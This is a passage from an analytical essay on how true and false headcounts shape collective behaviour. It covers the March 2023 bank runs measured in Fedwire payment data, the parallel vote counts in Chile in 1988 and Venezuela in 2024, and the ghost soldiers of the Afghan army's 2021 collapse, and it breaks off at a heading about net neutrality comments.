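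The larger limitation is that a fall in a bank's share price does not show that depositors withdrew their money. A separate study that tracked actual payments found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% in the crisis had a run. A tweet could have frightened shareholders without causing any withdrawals. Cookson and colleagues warn that false information on social media might one day start a run, but they did not test this, and the bad news that set off the run on Silicon Valley Bank was accurate.

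*Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) examines 160,000 tweets and finds that sentiment turned significantly more negative before the runs on SVB and Signature. A warning based on sentiment would help regulators only if it rarely gave false alarms, and even then they might have had only hours to act.

### Twenty-two runs and two failures

SVB was the most visible case, but many other banks had runs in the following days without the public noticing. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, identified these runs from confidential records of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system through which banks send each other large payments. A depositor who withdraws by wire sends the money to another bank, so a run shows up in the records as an unusually large net outflow.

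For each of 663 banks and each day, they calculated

z = (net payments received that day − the bank's usual average) / the usual day-to-day variation

where the variation is a standard deviation over the previous year. They counted a score below −5 as a run. A bank that normally breaks even, give or take $100 million, would have to lose more than $500 million in a day to qualify. Fewer than 0.2% of daily scores in the previous year had been that low, and the researchers excluded any bank that had ever had one.

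Twenty-two banks had a run by this measure. Five had one on Friday, March 10, and 19 had one on Monday, March 13, including two that had runs on both days. Only SVB and Signature failed in that period. On Friday most of the outflow came after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. By Tuesday the runs had stopped.

Large depositors were responsible for nearly all of the run. The value of payments leaving these banks more than tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20%. Activity in the system that handles most small transfers was almost normal. Ordinary customers might have followed later if the government had not guaranteed the deposits at SVB and Signature. GAO, the federal government's audit office, concludes that this guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. But large depositors at other banks, whose money the guarantee did not explicitly cover, kept sending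 payments throughout Monday, so these were not simply orders left over from the weekend.

Banks with less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits were more likely to have a run, but many that looked just as weak did not. The clearest difference was that 82% of the banks with runs had publicly traded shares, compared with 37% of the others (Liberty Street Economics, *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023*, 2024). All depositors can see a falling share price, and each knows that the others can see it too. This supports the view that depositors were reacting to each other as well as to the banks' finances.

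The Federal Reserve's system held a nearly exact count of the withdrawals as they happened, because every wire passed through it. The largest banks could see some of the withdrawals, because the money was arriving in their accounts. On Monday they cut their own payments to the banks with runs by more than a quarter but did not reduce their payments to other banks. Publishing the count would probably have frightened more depositors.

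The banks that survived gained time by borrowing. In the week of the runs, the median bank with a run lost deposits worth 4.0% of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5%. Three quarters of these banks ended the week with more cash than they started with. They sold hardly any securities; doing so would have meant accepting losses like the one that had alarmed SVB's customers. Almost all borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, and a smaller number borrowed heavily from the Fed. Most of the Fed's emergency loans that week came from the discount window, not the new program.

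These were the same lenders that SVB had turned to on Thursday. The survivors' success does not prove that faster borrowing would have saved SVB, because most of them lost a much smaller share of their deposits, and they had at least some warning from SVB's failure. By the end of June the average survivor had recovered its lost deposits, though it had to pay higher interest to do so. In the June 2026 revision of their study, Cipriani and colleagues add that insured deposits eventually replaced much of the lost uninsured money, which should make these banks less vulnerable to runs.

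First Republic got through March with a large infusion of cash from other banks, which American Banker credits with limiting its losses, but it failed on May 1. It had lost more than half its deposits to customers who could easily leave and had little reason to return.

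## Independent vote counts in Chile in 1988 and Venezuela in 2024

Independent counters can prepare for an election because, unlike a bank run, it has a known date. They also know who is eligible to vote and roughly when a false claim will come, because a government that means to lie about the result has to do it soon after the polls close. They can therefore notice the claim almost immediately and prepare most of the count in advance. Because the ballot is secret, the count reflects what people want even where preference falsification has kept them quiet in public.

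In Chile in 1988 and Venezuela in 2024, opponents of an authoritarian government used these advantages to show that it had lost. General Augusto Pinochet's government conceded the same night, but President Nicolás Maduro's government never conceded.

### From a polling station to a national estimate

A quick count estimates an election result from a random sample of polling stations. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), organisers draw the sample and post observers at each chosen station throughout election day. After officials there count the ballots, the observers record and report the totals. Analysts then check the reports and project the national result.

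The method is fast because officials all over the country count ballots at the same time, and the observers only have to pass on a few hundred totals. It is also more reliable than an exit poll, since it uses counted votes rather than voters' accounts of how they voted. But it assumes that the sampled stations counted honestly, which is why observers stay all day. Although a quick count can expose a false national total, it can't correct for citizens whom officials kept off the register.

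The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports election monitors abroad, gives the basic formula in *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count*:

margin of error = z × s / √n

Here n is the number of ballots sampled, s is the spread of the votes (at most 0.5 in a two-way race), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s at 0.5 and a margin of one percentage point, √n must be 1.96 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 98, so n is 9,604. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so the same n works for five million voters or fifty million.

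Nobody can draw 9,604 single ballots from boxes all over a country, so quick counts sample whole polling stations. Neighbours tend to vote alike, which means that the 300th ballot from one station adds less information than a ballot from somewhere else. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of ballots by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ballots per station and ρ is the intra-station correlation. If voters at the same station are no more alike than voters in general, ρ is 0, and if they all vote the same way, it is 1. With 300 ballots a station and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95. The sample then needs about 153,000 ballots, or 511 stations. In a country with much stronger local loyalties, where ρ might be 0.2, it needs about 1,950.

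NDI's example leaves this factor out. For Peru's 2001 presidential election, the organisers wanted a margin of error of 0.32 points at 99% confidence. Without the factor, this required about 163,000 voters, so at 160 voters a station they sampled 1,020 of Peru's 90,780 stations. If ρ was 0.05 there too, the true margin of error was about one point, three times their target. NDI does say that the real margin is larger than the one calculated from voters alone.

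The sample also never comes in complete. Groups running their first quick count typically receive about 75% of their data within about three hours, and the rest comes mostly from remote areas, which may vote differently. Organisers therefore add extra polling stations to the sample, especially rural ones. This doesn't help much in a very close race, because a sample with a one-point margin of error cannot establish who won if the lead is half a point.

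### Chile on the night of October 5, 1988

Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973. The constitution he pushed through in 1980 required a plebiscite in 1988, in which Chileans would vote Yes or No to another eight years of his rule. Sixteen opposition parties formed the No Command to campaign against him. They expected the government to distort the figures, as they believed it had in the 1978 and 1980 votes.

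The No Command decided to count every vote itself. According to Álvarez Rubio in *La hazaña del recuento paralelo del plebiscito de 1988*, engineers began designing the system in September 1987, more than a year before the plebiscite. Volunteers would collect results from more than 22,000 voting tables and take them to local centres, which would fax them on. The central computer had eight megabytes of memory and arrived only two days before the vote. In case it failed, the team had people ready to count by hand and a second computing centre at a secret address. They rehearsed three times, and a blackout on the eve of the vote tested their generators.

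The Committee for Free Elections, a nonpartisan group, ran a separate quick count from about a tenth of the tables. According to Merloe's *Standing with Democracy over Military Dictatorship*, as a precaution, each volunteer took reports from no more than 40 tables and relayed them to a hidden data centre. A bomb went off at the committee's official headquarters a few days before the vote.

Álvarez Rubio gives the figures that each side announced that night:

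| Time | Source | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:10 p.m. | Interior Ministry | 57.4% | 40.5% |
| 9:30 p.m. | Interior Ministry | 51.3% | 46.5% |
| 9:45 p.m. | Quick count, 735 tables | 42.6% | 55.2% |
| 10:00 p.m. | Interior Ministry | 54.1% | 45.8% |
| 10:00 p.m. | No Command | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| 10:30 p.m. | No Command | 39.9% | 57.8% |
| 11:15 p.m. | Quick count, 1,600 tables | 42.8% | 55.0% |
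| 2:00 a.m. | Interior Ministry | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| 2:15 a.m. | No Command | 42.0% | 57.0% |
| Days later | Official result | 43.0% | 54.7% |

The ministry's first figure came from less than 1% of the votes. Its third was followed by four hours of silence.

The quick count's first announcement was within half a point of the official result. With about 320 ballots a table and a ρ of 0.05, the formulas above give a margin of error of about 0.8 points for 735 tables, provided the first tables to report were typical of the sample. Early in the evening, the No Command had counted more than twice as many ballots as the first quick count, but they came from whichever tables reported first. The Los Angeles Times' *Both Sides Say They're Ahead in Chilean Vote* (1988) reported that the Command's count of 531,000 ballots put the No ahead by 62% to 37%. That overstated the No vote by about seven points.

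The committee could have published its figures sooner, but observers from the Latin American Studies Association found that it waited until it had results from 600 tables and had informed the Yes campaign. Waiting made the estimate more accurate, and telling the Yes campaign first probably made it harder to dismiss as propaganda.

### A false victory and its deadline

The ministry's slowness was part of a plan, according to a military informant whose account the CIA recorded. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, summarises the account from declassified US documents. The government would delay the results to agitate the opposition, then announce figures favouring the Yes side and call Yes voters into the streets to celebrate. When the opposition reacted and fighting broke out, the army would step in to restore order, giving the government an excuse to suspend the plebiscite.

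The plan depended on faking majority support, because real Yes voters would come out to celebrate only if they believed they had won. A count had to arrive within hours to be useful, since a correct figure the next morning would have done little to get soldiers to leave once they controlled the capital. The certified count was much too slow. Records of the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, Chile's electoral court, show that the judges were still reviewing the summary tables on November 5, a month after the vote.

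The street violence never began. Kornbluh's CIA informant said that the Carabineros, the national police, refused an order to lift the cordon that kept demonstrators out of the centre of Santiago. Merloe says the refusal came from the commander of the Santiago garrison, an army officer. Both accounts agree that someone the plan depended on refused to cooperate. The No Command also helped by asking its supporters to stay at home.

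### What the commanders knew

Pinochet still had another way to stay in power. Shortly after 1 a.m. he met the junta, made up of the commanders of the navy, air force and police and a general representing the army. He wanted the junta, which acted as Chile's legislature, to grant him extraordinary powers.

The best evidence that the independent counts mattered is in the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, which is based on an informant's account. Early in the evening the government had stopped sending official results to the junta's members over the army's network, so until the meeting they had to rely on figures from the No Command's parallel count. Without that count, they would have had to decide whether to support Pinochet with only the ministry's announcements, which showed him ahead.

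Officers also learned of the counts from people they had reason to trust. Merloe describes how Adolfo Suárez, a former prime minister of Spain who was leading a delegation of foreign observers, gave the results of both counts to leaders of National Renewal, a right-wing party that had campaigned for Yes. One of those leaders, Andrés Allamand, had watched a quick count in the Philippines the year before and understood the method. He telephoned military figures and told them that his party would not support a fraud. Another party leader, Sergio Jarpa, conceded on television that the No side had succeeded.

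General Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, told reporters as he arrived at the palace that the No seemed to have won. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's report, he said it to limit Pinochet's options. Any commander could have learned the result privately, but after Matthei spoke, each knew that the others and the public had heard it from a member of the junta. The statement was also hard to take back.

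In the meeting, Pinochet produced a document for the commanders to sign and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. The interior minister, Sergio Fernández, tried to argue that 43% was really a win. Matthei refused to sign and told Pinochet that he'd had his chance as the official candidate and lost. General Stange of the Carabineros and General Gordon of the army also refused when Pinochet asked them. The tension was so great that another general in the room collapsed with the first stage of a heart attack.

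At about 2 a.m., the ministry released figures showing a No victory. Fernández then conceded in public, and The Harvard Crimson's *Pinochet Concedes Defeat in Chile Vote* (1988) reported him saying the government would "abide by the results already known to the people". A reliable estimate had appeared about two and a half hours after the first false figure, and the government accepted it about seven hours after that false figure.

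### Counts, rivalries and foreign warnings

Merloe calls the independent counts instrumental in the junta's decision. He advises NDI, which funded both the No Command and the Committee for Free Elections, so he has an interest in crediting the counts. The Defense Intelligence Agency had no such interest, but it labelled its report as not fully evaluated, and the informant may have wanted to make Matthei look good.

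The commanders may well have turned against Pinochet anyway. At least two of the four had opposed making him the candidate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pinochet Loses by Big Margin in Chile* (1988), and Mellado Prado's *Plebiscito en Chile* identifies the navy and air force as the reluctant services. Matthei had already talked with Stange about the possibility that Pinochet would try to overturn a No victory. Below the commanders, an army general, Jorge Zincke, was also disloyal. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that he had indirectly warned an election-monitoring group about the plot.

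Foreign governments applied pressure too. After the US ambassador, Harry Barnes, warned Washington of a possible coup, American officials contacted the foreign and interior ministries, the army, the junta and Pinochet, and asked the British government to do the same. According to talking points published by the National Security Archive, Barnes told a Chilean official that his information came from senior army generals, so the plotters knew they had informers among them. On October 3 the State Department made its concern public. The Chilean government replied that it would respect the results, the Los Angeles Times reported.

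Splits and foreign warnings gave the commanders reasons to refuse Pinochet, but didn't show them on the night whether he had lost. He seems to have known it himself, since he asked for the powers to deal with his defeat. So the count probably did little to change anyone's opinion of him. It mattered because it left no doubt about the result while the commanders could still act on it, and because it let Matthei announce the result before the ministry did. If the commanders had all been loyal to Pinochet, the same figures would probably have changed nothing.

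The independent counts may have deterred some fraud before election day. Barnes thought Pinochet would rely on fraud if the race was close and on violence if he was clearly losing. A week before the vote, the U.S. Embassy in Santiago told Washington that it expected the count to be clean enough to give the right winner unless the result was extremely close. With two independent counts under way, the government had little chance of getting away with a false final total, and its main remaining option was delay. The deterrent effect is hard to prove because nobody can observe fraud that was never attempted.

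### Thirty thousand printed receipts

Venezuela voted on July 28, 2024. Maduro's main opponent was Edmundo González, who stood in for María Corina Machado after the authorities barred her from running. The government controlled the courts, the armed forces and the National Electoral Council. But the voting machines were hard to cheat with, as the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) explains. The Carter Center, an American organisation, had sent observers at the council's invitation.

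When the polls closed, each voting machine printed a results form, or *acta*, on security paper. Poll workers and party agents signed the form, which also had a digital signature and a code that people could scan with a phone to read the totals without copying errors. The machine then transmitted its result to Caracas, and party agents were entitled to a printed copy. Only three senior election officials could see the national results as they came in, but thousands of ordinary people already had the evidence needed to check them.

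The opposition organised volunteers to collect the forms. Officials in some places turned its agents away or refused them copies, but most agents got copies. They photographed the forms with their phones, and the opposition put the images and totals on a website where anyone could search for their polling station.

A few minutes after midnight, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner with 51.2% of the vote to González's 44.2%. It called the lead irreversible with 80% of the results in. By its own later figures, about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted then, and Maduro led by only 704,114.

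Those first totals look as if somebody had calculated them from percentages. The council gave Maduro 5,150,092 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. These are the whole numbers closest to exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total. If the last digits were random, the chance of this would be about one in 100 million. A careless official might have reconstructed the totals from rounded percentages for the announcement, but the council didn't need to do that if it had the real totals.

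Venezuela's electoral council has never published the 2024 results by polling station, although in earlier elections it had put such results online within hours, according to a news report reposted as FIPA's *Carter Center unable to verify Venezuela election results*. The council blamed a cyberattack on its website, but the Carter Center points out that it could still have given the parties the figures on a flash drive. In Los Angeles two years later, anyone who doubted the screenshot could check it against the county's records, but Venezuela's council provided no records for such a check. A second announcement on August 2 raised Maduro's share to 51.9%, but *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024), by the Colombian election-monitoring group MOE, notes that this too contained only national totals.

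The opposition released detailed data within about a day of the first announcement. By August 1 it had published forms from 24,533 of the 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7%.

This was slower than Chile's quick count, which took two and a half hours, but the result was more persuasive in one respect. People who hear a projection from a sample have to trust whoever drew it, whereas a voter who had heard the result read out at the local school could check that the form online showed the same numbers.

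### What the forms proved

The forms gave González 7,156,462 votes (67.1%) and Maduro 3,241,461 (30.4%). They were not a random sample, so the missing fifth could have been very different. The Carter Center therefore considered the worst case for González. The stations with missing forms had 3,576,544 registered voters, fewer than González's lead of 3,915,001 votes. Even if all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%.

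This argument uses no sampling theory, but it works only with a big lead and nearly complete coverage. If González had led by ten points instead of 37, the forms from four fifths of the stations could not have ruled out a Maduro victory in this way, and analysts would have had to estimate how the missing stations voted.

The government said that the opposition had forged the forms. The Carter Center's team examined original forms and found the expected security paper, signatures and codes. It also compared the published totals from 100 randomly chosen stations with the photographs and found no discrepancies. The photographs varied in quality, as expected if thousands of people had taken them on their own phones. A Venezuelan fact-checking group looked at photos and videos of results that people had posted on social media, and these also matched the forms.

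If the forms were fake, the government could easily have shown it by releasing other copies. The electoral council had received a paper copy from every station, and agents of the ruling party had copies too, but neither has published any. The council also cancelled three planned post-election audits, one of which would have compared a random sample of machines with their paper ballots and with the totals in Caracas.

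Maduro instead asked the supreme court on July 31 to review the results, and the court confirmed his victory on August 22. It published no method and excluded the opposition's agents. Videos showed masked staff looking through what seemed to be results forms. Someone who did not follow the details would have heard that each side had its own verification, and a government can benefit from that impression even if few people believe its version.

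### Why the armed forces did not change sides

The armed forces had plenty of information. More than 230,000 soldiers guarded the election and had custody of the machines and voting materials. A Carter Center expert told the Organization of American States that the ruling party and others involved "know the truth", CBS News reported.

No declassified records show what Venezuela's commanders said to each other that week, so their reasons are less certain than those of the Chilean junta. But many had a great deal to lose. Officers held ministries and ran state companies. US prosecutors had charged the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, with drug trafficking in 2020, and the International Criminal Court was investigating possible crimes against humanity in Venezuela. For an officer who feared prison under a new government, proof that Maduro had lost was a reason to defend him. More junior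 officers had less to fear, but military counterintelligence watched them closely and had jailed suspected plotters before.

Proof of how people had voted also did not show an officer what other officers would do. To turn against Maduro safely, he needed to know that enough of them would join him, and asking them was dangerous. Civilians faced a milder version of the same problem. Protests began at once, and by August 20 the human rights group Foro Penal had counted more than 1,500 arrests.

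In Chile, the four members of the junta could settle the matter in one meeting. Pinochet wanted their signatures, so they could stop him by refusing to sign, and Matthei already had some idea of where Stange stood. Accepting defeat would also let them keep most of what they had. Under the constitution, Pinochet remained president and the junta stayed in place until March 1990. Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, and the military kept wide powers over civilian governments. The political right could hope to win the presidential election due in 1989.

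Chilean officers had some of the same fears. Kornbluh quotes a CIA report from May 1988 that the army greatly feared a civilian government would help the United States pursue the case of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister murdered with a car bomb in Washington. However, the officers were giving up power under rules they had written themselves. Nobody had offered Venezuela's commanders equally reliable protection. A count published three hours after the polls closed would not have changed that, so the verification delay probably did not decide the outcome in Venezuela.

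Maduro began a new term in January 2025. By then González had fled to Spain after a judge ordered his arrest. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Maduro in a raid on Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and the armed forces recognised her.

The count seems to have contributed at most indirectly to Maduro's removal. It gave foreign governments strong grounds to treat him as illegitimate, which probably made the raid easier to justify. But American prosecutors first charged him in 2020, four years before the vote, and his removal did not put the winner of the election in office.

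## The collapse of the Afghan army in 2021

In Afghanistan in 2021, soldiers were in danger if they stayed loyal alone, whereas Venezuelan officers were in danger if they turned against Maduro without enough others. An Afghan soldier who fought on after the neighbouring posts had surrendered could expect to run out of ammunition and die. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had fought the government and its American allies for almost twenty years, took most districts through negotiated surrenders rather than battles.

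In this case, the losing side had the false headcount. On paper the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, but some existed only on the payroll. Much of the evidence comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the US office that audited American spending there, and especially its *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). The Defense and State Departments mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions, so it relied heavily on former officials, many of whom had reason to blame somebody else.

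### Ghost soldiers

A ghost soldier is a name on the payroll whose salary somebody else collects. The name may belong to a man who has deserted or died, or to nobody. The practice was about as old as the new Afghan army. In 2002 Ashraf Ghani, then finance minister and later president, confronted the defence minister, Mohammed Fahim, for inventing tens of thousands of soldiers. Fahim reportedly told the country's leader, Hamid Karzai, that he wanted to murder Ghani, and Karzai replied that many others did too.

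Stars and Stripes (2015) reported that inspectors who visited Afghan units in 2015 found some missing up to a third of their supposed personnel. On one army roster in Herat, the signature spaces contained check marks, all apparently made by one person.

Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 were real in 2021. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, said that at least 80% were ghosts, which would leave 60,000 at most. Atta Noor, a northern strongman, estimated that there were 50,000 to 100,000 soldiers. Masoud Andarabi, interior minister until March 2021, said his ministry could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 local police it was paying. Shortly before the collapse, one official reportedly learned that 700 police were defending Kandahar City, not the 14,000 he had believed. But some former army officers told SIGAR that ghosts had stopped being a serious problem in the army by then.

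How hard the army seems to have fought depends partly on how large it was. A former deputy defence minister said that 4,000 members of the security forces died between July 1 and August 15, 2021. That is one in 75 if the forces had 300,000 members, but one in 15 if they had 60,000. The day after Kabul fell, President Joe Biden said the Afghan military had collapsed "sometimes without trying to fight" (quoted in Task & Purpose). That was true in places, but The Intercept (2023) points out that tens of thousands of Afghans had died fighting the Taliban during the war.

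### A biometric count that never finished

In January 2016, the American command that trained the Afghan forces began planning a computer system to tie each salary to one identifiable person. The Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS) would combine personnel files, attendance records and pay, and check identities against a separate biometric database. A contractor started work in March 2016. According to SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), recruits had to pass background and medical checks, provide biometric and bank details, and complete any basic training they needed. Personnel staff then entered their attendance, and the system calculated their pay.

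Nearly three years into the project, the American command had still not validated the records, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel* (2019). The command declared the system fully operational at the defence ministry in October 2019, but the interior ministry never finished entering the police into the system.

Part of the delay was administrative. Police files lacked information the system required, and the police could recruit and lose hundreds of men within days. Andarabi also blamed political interference and local paper records that were not connected to APPS. A more serious problem was that the Afghan ministries entered the data. Payenda accused officials "all the way to the top" of sharing in the ghosts' pay, which would mean that some of the people responsible for an accurate count stood to lose money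 from it.

By mid-June 2021, the American command reported that it had biometrically enrolled and validated 97% of defence ministry personnel and 97.8% of interior ministry personnel. SIGAR's auditors found reasons to doubt this. Among 175,195 defence ministry records, they found 7,100 duplicate national identification numbers and 1,009 invalid ones. Two records gave a birth year of 1900, and one gave 2050 as the year the person joined the force. The contract required APPS, the pay system, to have an electronic link to the biometric database, but the auditors found that it had none. The command said it began monthly comparisons of the two sets of records in August 2020, yet 7,714 of the biometric reference numbers in the pay system did not appear in the database.

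The duplicate and invalid numbers amount to less than 5% of the records, far short of Payenda's 80%. But these checks cannot detect a man who enrolled properly and then deserted, because he still has a valid identity number and matching biometric data. The system could therefore have enrolled 97% of the force while a large part of it was missing. Finding the missing men required visiting the posts and counting the people there, and the COVID pandemic stopped those visits. After that, American officials told SIGAR, they "lost all validation of actual time and attendance".

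More than five years after work on the system began, nobody had a trustworthy count of the army. Payenda said senior officials did not grasp the extent of the problem until the last weeks of the war.

### From outposts to the capital

The United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on February 29, 2020, under which all American troops and contractors would leave Afghanistan within 14 months. The Afghan government was not a party to it. Afghan soldiers had relied on the Americans to prevent heavy losses and to make the Afghan government pay them. General Sami Sadat, who later commanded the army corps in Helmand province, told SIGAR that the average soldier went into "survival mode" and became open to other offers.

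The Taliban would cut the roads to an outpost, surround it, and then telephone the commander or send village elders with an offer to let his men leave alive if he handed over the post and its weapons. One district police chief in Wardak province received more than ten calls before he surrendered on May 11, 2021. In Laghman province that month, at least 120 soldiers and police left seven outposts safely after ten days of negotiations. Many of the elders were Taliban supporters picked for the task, and some commanders refused to speak to them.

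The messages mixed true and false claims. The elders were often right that reinforcements weren't coming, but the Taliban also falsely claimed that the United States had secretly agreed to give them particular districts. Parts of the Doha agreement were secret, so a commander could not check whether it covered his district. Even SIGAR asked for the secret annexes and did not get them. Jonathan Schroden, a security analyst, told SIGAR that the false claims seemed more damaging than anything in the agreement.

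Each surrender made the next more likely, even when nobody intended it. A former senior official described police who had not been paid for months and accepted the Taliban's offer of forgiveness and travel money. Nearby soldiers concluded that the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be slaughtered, so they ran too. In the border district of Spin Boldak, the Taliban used loudspeakers to tell policemen who were still fighting that their commanders had already surrendered.

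| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 14 | Biden announces that all US troops will leave by September 11 |
| May | At least 200 soldiers surrender at six bases in Baghlan; 26 posts in four other provinces surrender after talks |
| June 19 | The Taliban control 134 of 407 districts and contest another 178 |
| July 2 | US forces leave Bagram, their main air base |
| July 31 | The Taliban attack major airports in Kandahar and Herat provinces |
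| August 6 | The first provincial capital falls |
| August 15 | Ghani flees and the Taliban enter Kabul |
| September 6 | The last provincial capital, in Panjshir, falls |

In the ten days from August 6, the Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces. They had needed about as long in May to persuade seven outposts in Laghman to surrender. Their spokesmen announced each captured police headquarters and prison on Twitter. Most of these posts were true, so fact-checkers could have done little about them.

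### Expected, but not so soon

Many American officials saw that the Afghan government might fall. In February 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, warned Pakistani officials that an early withdrawal could bring it down. In March John Sopko, the head of SIGAR, warned that the government "probably would face collapse" after a full withdrawal, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HFAC Afghanistan Report Executive Summary* (2024). In April US intelligence agencies judged a peace deal within a year unlikely and noted that the Taliban were confident of winning by force.

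American analysts greatly overestimated how long the government would last. In June, news reports described an intelligence assessment that it could fall six months after the Americans left. On August 11, officials were telling reporters that Kabul might fall within 90 days. It fell four days later. SIGAR blames the overestimates on a failure to account for morale, which the military's assessment tools did not measure. Inflated troop numbers may also have contributed. But even with a perfect headcount, analysts would have had to guess how many surrenders each soldier needed to see before he gave up.

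Afghan leaders were working to an even slower timetable. On June 25 Ghani told Biden that his goal for the next six months was to stabilise the situation. On August 14, the day before Kabul fell, the army chief presented a plan to revive the collapsed army corps in two weeks and consolidate them over another four months.

More evidence about American expectations may still emerge. KabulNow (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon was still preparing the conclusions of its review of the withdrawal. The Afghanistan War Commission's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) says the commission will seek the release of unpublished government information alongside its final report, due in August 2027.

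### Where the collapse became irreversible

The American decision to withdraw set the collapse in motion, but the collapse could still have been stopped after that. SIGAR's interim report of May 2022 called the decision the "single most important factor" in the collapse, VOA reported. But Afghan forces fought on for more than a year after the Doha agreement, and by July 2020 their commandos were carrying out almost all their missions without American troops beside them. The United States could also have changed course. As late as July 23, 2021, Biden promised Ghani air support if he produced a clear military strategy.

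The loss of air support and supplies is a better candidate. American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them in the two months before the Doha agreement. The monthly average fell from about 620 in 2019 to just over 80 after the agreement. The Afghan air force could not fill the gap, and foreign contractors did most of its maintenance. Three quarters of the American-funded aircraft maintainers left between April and June 2021. Contractors could repair a Black Hawk helicopter within 24 hours, but after June damaged ones had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. Many checkpoints could get food and ammunition only by air, so it was increasingly true, as some commanders were told, that nobody would come to help them.

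This also explains why losing the first provincial capitals was so damaging. The Taliban had seized Kunduz in 2015 and held it for 15 days before the government retook it with American help. That defeat did not bring down the other provinces. In August 2021 the Taliban captured seven northern provinces in five days, and the government had no comparable way to take them back.

Ghani's decision to flee on August 15 affected when Kabul fell more than whether it fell. A squadron commander had 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots ready to defend the city, but once the president left, everyone who could fly an aircraft fled to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Some officials believe Kabul would not have fallen that day if he had stayed. But by then six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, in Helmand, fought on for two days until it received orders to stop.

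The collapse probably became irreversible in late June or early July. The Taliban held a third of the districts by then, and the government was losing the ability to supply or rescue its outposts. American air power might still have saved some cities, but the government could no longer have recovered just by exposing the Taliban's false claims, because the outposts really were isolated.

### Why soldiers stopped fighting

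The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, wrote that many Afghan fighters fight only as long as they are paid and believe they can win. Both conditions failed in 2021. Pay depends on the government, while belief in winning depends largely on what other fighters will do.

Some units lacked supplies, motivation or local support, and better information about other units would not have solved these problems. A surrounded garrison in the Jaghatu district of Ghazni province had run out of food and was drinking rainwater. It held out for only an hour and a half when the Taliban attacked. Many soldiers had gone months without pay, and a former interior minister said that nobody wanted to die for Ghani. In mid-2020 the government had also replaced about 100 of the 364 district police chiefs, often with young officers who had no local ties and could not rally people to defend their districts.

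Other men, including the soldiers who ran after the police left, stopped fighting because of what they thought others were doing. One way to tell the two groups apart is to ask whether a unit would have held if it had been certain that its neighbours would. The garrison in Jaghatu probably could not have held for long, whereas the policemen in Spin Boldak might have. Nobody has sorted the surrenders this way, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed.

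The causes also reinforced each other. When soldiers surrendered because they expected others to, the Taliban gained their weapons and the next outpost lost a neighbour that might have helped it. A mistaken belief that the position was hopeless could therefore become true within days. The run on Silicon Valley Bank reinforced itself in a similar way.

Afghan factions had often changed sides before, sometimes in the middle of a battle. Switching early is less risky for people who expect that they can switch back. But in 2021, soldiers who surrendered their posts usually also gave up their weapons, and the army they might have rejoined soon disappeared.

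Soldiers considering surrender also had to trust the Taliban's promise not to take revenge, which they could not check beforehand. Human Rights Watch found that between August 15 and October 31, 47 former members of the security forces who had surrendered or been captured were killed or went missing. The United Nations reported 160 extrajudicial killings in the Taliban's first ten months in power. This evidence might have made soldiers reconsider surrendering, but it came after they had decided.

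### What a true count would have done

In Afghanistan, unlike in the growth model from the first section, the faked supporters belonged to the side that people were leaving, so exposing them would have helped the Taliban. Suppose the army has 60,000 real soldiers and 240,000 ghosts who exist only on the payroll, and each real soldier stays as long as he believes that at least 100,000 people are staying. If the real soldiers all trust the payroll, they all stay. If somebody publishes the true count and they all believe it, they all leave, even though none of them likes the government any less.

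This example probably exaggerates how much soldiers trusted the payroll. A man at a checkpoint can see how many others are there, and auditors had written publicly about ghost soldiers for years without starting a wave of desertions. The false figures seem to have misled officials in Kabul and Washington more than the men at the front. Still, a soldier whose post was half empty could hope that the next one was full. A credible national figure would have removed that hope, and every soldier would have known that the others had lost it too. General Matthei's statement to reporters in Chile worked the same way.

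The effect would also have depended on when the count came. Before 2020, American air power protected the army whatever its true size, much as the government's guarantee protected weak banks in March 1933. An accurate count then could have helped the government move its real soldiers from scattered checkpoints to places worth defending. American officials had urged this for years, but Afghan leaders resisted, partly because they did not want to look weak. Schroden described a real fear that if they gave up checkpoints, "the dominos would rapidly fall against them".

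By the summer of 2021, American protection was ending. According to Payenda, Afghan leaders concluded that the army needed six months to recover, far longer than it had. Publishing the count then would have exposed the army's weakness without giving the government time to correct it.

Hiding the true number, or not knowing it, didn't help the government either. Officials who believe that 14,000 police are defending a city have no reason to send help to the 700 who are there. A count shared only with senior commanders and the Americans could have corrected such mistakes without alarming the soldiers. But it would have been hard to keep secret, because some of the officials who needed to see it were probably collecting the ghosts' pay.

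## Unverified headcounts: the US net neutrality comments and Nepal's Discord vote

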